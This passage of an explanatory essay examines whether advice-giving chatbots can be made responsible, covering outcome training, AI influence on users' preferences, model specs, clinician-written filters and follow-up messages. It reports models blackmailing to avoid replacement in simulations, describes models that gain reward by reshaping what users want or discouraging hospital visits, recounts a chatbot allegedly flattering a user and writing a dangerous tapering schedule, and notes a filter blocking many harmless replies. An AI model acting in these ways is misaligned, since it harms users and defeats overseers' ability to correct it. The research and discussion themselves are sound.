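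The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the trial that comes closest to testing whether advice works. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed their health, careers or relationships with versions of the chatbot that differed in how safety-minded and concrete they were and whether they knew personal details. A ninth group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said that they had followed it, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Those who had sought personal advice were hardly more cautious about serious matters, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said that they had followed the advice.

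Following the advice did not make them better off than the hobby group. Their well-being was slightly lower right after the conversation and about the same by the follow-up. People who said they had followed advice felt better than those who had not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. It may only mean that people who are ready to change things tend both to follow advice and to feel better.

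The trial can't show that chatbot advice is safe. The participants had only one conversation and reported their own behaviour, and none went without a chatbot. Software also removed any reply that looked harmful, and 22 participants would otherwise have received one. About 6% to 8% of each group developed signs of depression or anxiety during the study or got noticeably worse, with no clear difference between groups. But if the groups were of similar size, the hobby group had only about 250 people, so the trial would probably have missed any increase smaller than one from 7% to 12%.

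People don't follow every kind of advice so readily. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. Still, advice can change what people do without measurably changing how they feel, which is a problem for outcome training because it would leave very little to train on.

A provider could detect small changes in common outcomes fairly easily. To find a 20% reduction in a problem that affects 7% of users, it would need about 4,700 people in each group, rather than the 3.5 million needed for a rare problem. But average well-being, like average ratings, can hide rare harms. If one user in 10,000 became worse off by three standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.0003 standard deviations, so the provider would have to measure such harms separately, using the much larger groups.

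A provider that only compares replies with each other may also overlook that asking a person could be better than any of them. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than people who gave it up for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly, and they mostly used AI for practical tasks, so the result is weak evidence about people in distress. But if it also holds for them, a model trained to improve its users' welfare would sometimes refer them to other people, which its provider might not want.

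### Rewarding a model for changing people

Suppose a provider overcame all these obstacles, asked every user a year later how life was going, and rewarded the model for good answers. The model could get good answers either by improving a user's life or by changing what she wants until she is happy with the life she has. A man who worries about having no friends could sincerely report the same satisfaction whether the model helped him find some or gradually led him to feel that he didn't need any.

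Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this objection formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every event with one fixed reward function $R$. They instead use $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, so she may come to judge an event bad that she would earlier have judged good.

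In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the idea and scores it at −100. After one exposure he has become a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, three exposures are worth

$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100,$$

so it pays to convert him. If the system uses only his final judgment, even one exposure pays, because the Bob who objected no longer exists to be asked. Carroll and colleagues say that this second rule gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. Asking users a year later how things turned out would be a version of it.

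RLHS doesn't solve the problem, because its theory treats the user's preferences as fixed. Hindsight corrects a shopper's false belief about a television, but a convert who looks back on his conversion will approve of it, because he is judging it by the preferences it gave him.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which students and members of an online sample spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a plain online journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. That could be good for someone who was going to study medicine to please her parents, but bad for someone who really wanted to be a doctor. The questionnaires measured how committed people were, so a provider couldn't tell from the scores which changes to reward.

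The obvious remedy is to judge everything by what the person wanted at the beginning. Carroll and colleagues answer with the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. A suicidal patient may also be glad a year later that nobody did what he wanted, so a rule against changing people would rule out much of what therapy is for. They compare eight possible rules and find a weakness in each:

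| Whose judgment the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It may pay to change her early so that she is easier to please later |
| The person's at the end | Any change is acceptable if she ends up approving of it |
| The person's at the start | The AI may hold her to views that she would have outgrown |
| The judgment she would have reached without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that judgment |
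| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right after each action | The AI can still influence her, and it ignores later harm |
| That of an ideal version of her | Somebody has to choose the ideal |
| That of every version of her she might become | There may be nothing they all agree on |

The last rule is their own proposal. It permits an AI to influence someone only if

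$$EU_\theta(\text{AI acts}) \ge EU_\theta(\text{AI does nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected value of the result as judged by the person in state of mind $\theta$, and $\theta$ covers every state she might reach. A chatbot could explain a drug's leaflet under this rule, because hardly any version of the user would object. But it could not help someone leave a cult if her present self, or any self she might become, would rather it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too strict and doubt that a neat solution exists. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

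A therapist can also change what a patient wants, but usually sees her for only an hour a week, and other people in her life can notice if she is changing for the worse. A popular chatbot can talk to someone all night, and training would push it toward whatever kind of influence raised the scores across millions of users, including kinds no one at the company had thought of.

### Who decides what a good outcome is

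One partial answer is to measure outcomes that don't depend on what the user has come to want, such as deaths, seizures and hospital admissions. But a model could still make some of these figures look better in harmful ways. If a provider rewarded it for fewer hospital admissions, for example, it might learn to discourage sick people from going to hospital. Deaths are harder to misrepresent, but they are rare, and a model trained only to prevent them would not be penalized for leaving its users lonely or misinformed.

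Another answer is to ask users at the start what they want help with and what kinds of influence they would accept, and to judge the results by their answers. A user could say that she wants to drink less and wants the chatbot to remind her of this when she no longer feels like cutting down. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people express such preferences about their own preferences may be useful, though their present model doesn't allow it directly. This is close to how a patient and a therapist agree on goals, and it gives the user more say than any formula would. But people often can't foresee what they will need. Wan wanted to think and speak quickly in interviews, and a chatbot rewarded for helping her do that might still have written the schedule, whereas her neurologist would have judged the result by how many seizures she had.

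The provider would probably choose the measure if nobody else did, and it has a commercial interest in measures that improve with use of its product. A health regulator would have a weaker conflict of interest, but it would be deciding what counts as a good life for hundreds of millions of people, some of whom would reasonably disagree. People agree much more easily about serious harms. Almost everyone thinks a preventable death is a bad outcome, whatever they think about careers or friendships.

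A provider could use what later happens to users to test models rather than to train them. It could train a new version by other means, compare its rate of serious harm with the old version's, and release it only if the rate was no higher. Training would then select much less strongly for ways of lowering the measured rate, though some selection would remain if the provider tried many versions and kept the one with the lowest rate. An outside body could choose in advance which harms to count and hold the records linking users to those harms, so that the provider would not be the only judge of its own results.

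## Designing an assistant to behave responsibly

A provider can train its model to act as a responsible adviser would, without waiting to learn what happens to users. When Bowen Wan asked about lowering her dose, such an adviser would have declined to write a schedule, asked about seizures, urged her to ring her neurologist and checked on her a few days later. An adviser can do all this without fearing a lawsuit or feeling guilt, just as a heart monitor reliably warns nurses about a failing heart without either.

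Many of a clinician's functions need only reliable conduct of this kind. They include recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty, refusing to give dangerous instructions, referring a patient to someone better qualified and correcting a mistake. Other functions, such as justifying a treatment to a licensing board, need answerability. A better-designed chatbot might have kept Wan alive, but no design could have made it answerable to her parents after her death.

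### Published rules of behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the Wan family are using against the company in court. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance on users' wellbeing, which Jason Wolfe of OpenAI summarised in a post reproduced in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. The model should acknowledge the feelings of a user who shows signs of delusion or mania without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. It should also avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The second rule is at "root" level, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not to increase revenue or to keep users in the app when staying doesn't benefit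 them.

Medical advice is harder to write a rule for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls harmful requests from users particularly challenging, because respecting the user's choice conflicts directly with preventing harm. OpenAI has generally wanted its models to inform users without giving regulated advice, the kind that needs a licence. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average but did worse on regulated advice. OpenAI has since revised the rules. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another on 29 October.

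In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its chatbot, Claude, to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position, and to work carefully even if nobody will check. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on it for emotional support, it should give that support while encouraging them to seek it elsewhere too. Anthropic also wants Claude to own its mistakes and learn from them, though a deployed model can't carry a lesson into conversations with other users.

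Anthropic leaves details about medical advice to supplementary guidelines. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany complains that the constitution gives only a few broad examples of what such guidelines might cover, and that their sources are unclear. An outsider therefore can't tell from the constitution what Claude should do when somebody asks how to stop taking a drug.

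### How a written rule reaches the weights

A published rule changes nothing until the provider trains a model on it. OpenAI described one method in 2024, called deliberative alignment, which works roughly like this:

1. A model receives a user's message together with the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning and a reply.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and software keeps the best ones.
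3. The training program adjusts the chat model's weights until it produces similar reasoning and replies without having the rules in front of it.
4. In a further round of reinforcement learning, a model with the rules scores new replies.

Anthropic uses its constitution in a broadly similar way. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic) explains that Claude uses the document to help write training conversations and rank possible replies. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of principles.

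Unlike ratings, a rule can include what neurologists have learned from many patients, so a model can learn that tapering medication quickly is dangerous before any of its users has a seizure. But the score still depends on how the reply reads. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. The model rarely knows a user's full situation or what she will do with the answer.

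Providers therefore test the results. After the October 2025 changes, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, language models grade the replies in these tests, so the tests' value depends on how well a language model can apply a written rule.

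### Rules written by clinicians

A provider can also apply rules outside the model, by checking each reply before the user sees it. Software engineers and AI researchers usually write such rules. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, instead had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology correct and finalise four rules that the research team had drafted:

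- If the user seems to be in crisis or is discussing self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers.
- If the user's distress or impairment is at least moderate, the reply must suggest seeing a professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a drug that it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give numerical targets or approve of the behaviour.

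A language model first answers sixteen factual questions about the user's message and the proposed reply, such as whether the reply names a drug. For one of them, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, an exact text search replaces the model's answer. Ordinary software then applies the rules. It lets the reply through, adds a line recommending a professional, or replaces the reply with a fallback message. The drug rule, for example, is

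$$\text{block} = \text{names a drug} \wedge (\text{gives a dose} \vee \text{gives instructions}),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or".

A tapering schedule would break this rule if it named lamotrigine, but not if it left out the drug's name, even if the user had just mentioned the drug. Another part of the system partly covers this loophole by treating any question about the quantity of a medication as a sign of crisis, which means the reply must include a crisis number and a referral. But a reply that included both and didn't name the drug could still give the schedule and pass both checks.

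Lyu and colleagues compared their system with a language model that judged replies directly from the same written rules. The two reached the same final decision on only 104 of 294 conversations. The language model marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis number as missing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it answered yes for 54 of them. This is a reason for caution when using language models as graders, although it concerns one model, Llama 3.3, and one set of instructions.

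The clinicians' system made more mistakes of another kind:

| | Clinicians' rules | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms about a missing crisis number | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missing crisis numbers that it overlooked | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in a sample of harmless conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

After a revision, the system blocked 16% of its replies to 500 borderline health questions, up from 6%. The new rules caused little of this increase. The team had also reworded the factual questions, after which the language model more often failed to settle on an answer, and the software assumes the more dangerous answer whenever one is unknown. If it had ignored the unknowns, it would have blocked 24 replies instead of 80. Only 56 of the 500 replies went through unchanged. The clinicians saw this drawback and kept the cautious setting.

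Lyu and colleagues say the system is not ready for users. Its rules come from two clinicians on their own team, and the more experienced clinician's label settled disagreements on 52 of the 94 messages that both had labelled. A language model still supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts. The system examines one message and one reply at a time, so it could easily miss a danger that builds up over weeks, as Wan's did.

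The system provides a little answerability. If it blocks a reply, an investigator can find the rule that caused the block and ask the people who wrote it why they did. Those people can also change the rule, but they can explain only why the system blocked the reply, not why the chatbot wrote it.

### Repairing a damaged conversation

Good therapists follow rules, but they also try to notice "ruptures", moments when the working relationship breaks down, for instance because a patient feels misunderstood or agrees without meaning it. Repairing ruptures is associated with better results and fewer patients dropping out.

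For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), Lee, Zhong and colleagues wrote 21 short conversations between a chatbot and a user, each containing at least one rupture. ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 sorted the ruptures into six broad categories and agreed with the researchers every time. The 22 human experts, who included trainees, agreed with the researchers 73% of the time.

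The models' instructions contained the definitions behind the researchers' labels, so the models were not necessarily better at understanding people. Experts who knew the classification well also agreed with it 80% of the time, compared with 64% for those who didn't. Some of the experts' disagreement reflected reasonable doubt. One pointed out that a client who gives short answers may be withdrawing or may always talk like that.

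The models did less well at repair. Experts rated their replies 2.99 out of 5 on average, and often complained that the replies offered solutions too quickly or attributed feelings to users that they hadn't expressed. The experts described asking open questions, explaining why they had suggested something, and sometimes apologising when they had misjudged the pace or the technique. Many thought the replies were a reasonable first step, and several said that none would make matters worse.

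Nobody rated the experts' own repairs in the same way, so it is hard to say how far behind the models were. The models also had to choose one strategy and write one reply, while the experts could describe several steps. Even a model that repaired ruptures perfectly might not have helped Wan, because the chatbot's alleged flattery would have given her little reason to feel misunderstood.

### Asking a week later what happened

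An assistant could also follow up on its advice. ChatGPT already has most of what this requires. It can store notes about users, and since January 2025 it has let some of them schedule messages. If a man asks how to come off a sleeping pill, the software could save a note and set a timer to start a new conversation a week later, in which the model asks how he has slept. The software would then save his answer as another note.

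This could help him if the question led him to mention a symptom while there was still time to act. In Lambert's trials, patients who were doing badly improved more when their therapists received warnings, but those therapists could change the treatment. A chatbot that asks about symptoms and then dismisses them doesn't provide that benefit. Wan reported her symptoms without being asked, so follow-up would mainly help people who ask once and don't return. Some of the people in most danger won't reply, and the assistant may have nobody else to ask.

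A weekly question from the assistant would give the provider information about outcomes that is otherwise expensive to collect. It would also give the provider a reason to bring the user back to its app, and outsiders may not be able to tell a caring question from a marketing message. The question could also deepen the emotional reliance that OpenAI says it wants to avoid. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which includes memory, so the Spec alone doesn't determine how often ChatGPT should message users first.

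The man's answer, like any stored note, would affect only his own later conversations. It would not change the model's weights, so even if he reported a seizure, the next person to ask about the same pill would be no safer until the provider trained a new version on answers like his.

### Threats and rewards in the prompt

Someone who thinks good advice requires a personal stake might try to give a model one by threatening it or offering it money. Lennart Meincke and colleagues tested both methods in 2025, after Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in May that models tend to do better if people threaten them. Neither method generally made a significant difference to the models' scores on difficult multiple-choice questions. Some wordings helped or hurt on particular questions, but unpredictably.

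The result is a reason to doubt that threats make models work harder, but it is weaker evidence about advice. Exam questions measure what a model knows and how well it reasons, while the fear of a lawsuit is supposed to make a doctor check for things she might otherwise overlook. A threat might conceivably make a model check more too, but a provider could train it to check without one.

Giving a model something it acts to protect could make it less safe. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

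### Trust that nobody stands behind

A chatbot may cause harm by seeming responsible. If it remembers a user's seizure, asks about it kindly and apologises for its earlier advice, she may reasonably assume that somebody is looking after her. A doctor who behaves this way usually knows the patient and can be held responsible for the treatment, but a chatbot can behave this way when no such person exists.

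Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that phrases such as "I'm here for you" make an exchange feel mutual although only the user is vulnerable. They call this "empathy without consequence". Because the same chat window serves every purpose, people can also move from asking about homework to discussing private distress without deciding to consult an adviser.

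Some evidence supports this worry. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gave "warm, empathetic, and helpful" as the default style, although training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. Cheng's participants trusted the chatbot more when it endorsed their behaviour. Apologies may also increase trust. Zahra Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) found that people generally preferred a chatbot's apology when it explained the error. But a model can write a convincing but false explanation, and a user who accepts it may trust the next answer more than she should.

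A defender of good manners can reply that trust is a mistake only when it exceeds the system's reliability. If a chatbot reliably sends people with chest pain to hospital, they are right to trust it to do that, regardless of who is responsible for it. A chatbot's manner can also reduce misplaced trust. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They still relied too much on some wrong answers, and they were not making decisions about their own health.

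This reply works for users' trust in the advice, but not for their belief that someone will be held responsible for it. A provider could address that belief by saying that no clinician is following the conversation and naming the department that will investigate complaints. The provider would need to have such a department, and the statement would have to appear when the user asks for advice.

### Systems that are less like people

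Ghosh and colleagues would rather see more AI in specialised tools that use menus, sliders and structured searches instead of conversation, and that don't use the word "I". Users would choose a tool for a particular task, see its sources and how uncertain its results were, and make the final judgement themselves. Where chatbots remain, they should offer several views on questions that have no single answer.

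This seems promising for medication. A tool could take the drug and dose as input, show the leaflet's warning about stopping suddenly, and include an option to call the prescriber. It could not have answered 158 expressions of worry with reassurance. But Ghosh and colleagues do not test whether people fare better with such tools, and Cheng found that replacing a warm style with a neutral one did not significantly change people's judgements. A form can also contain bad advice, and its plain appearance might make that advice look more official.

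Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation benefits some people, including some disabled users and people learning a language. They object to making it the standard way to use AI. A provider could keep the chat window for most purposes and switch to a plainer tool when a user asks about changing a medication dose. Switching tools would be much less useful to someone who feels hopeless at three in the morning, because she wants a conversation.
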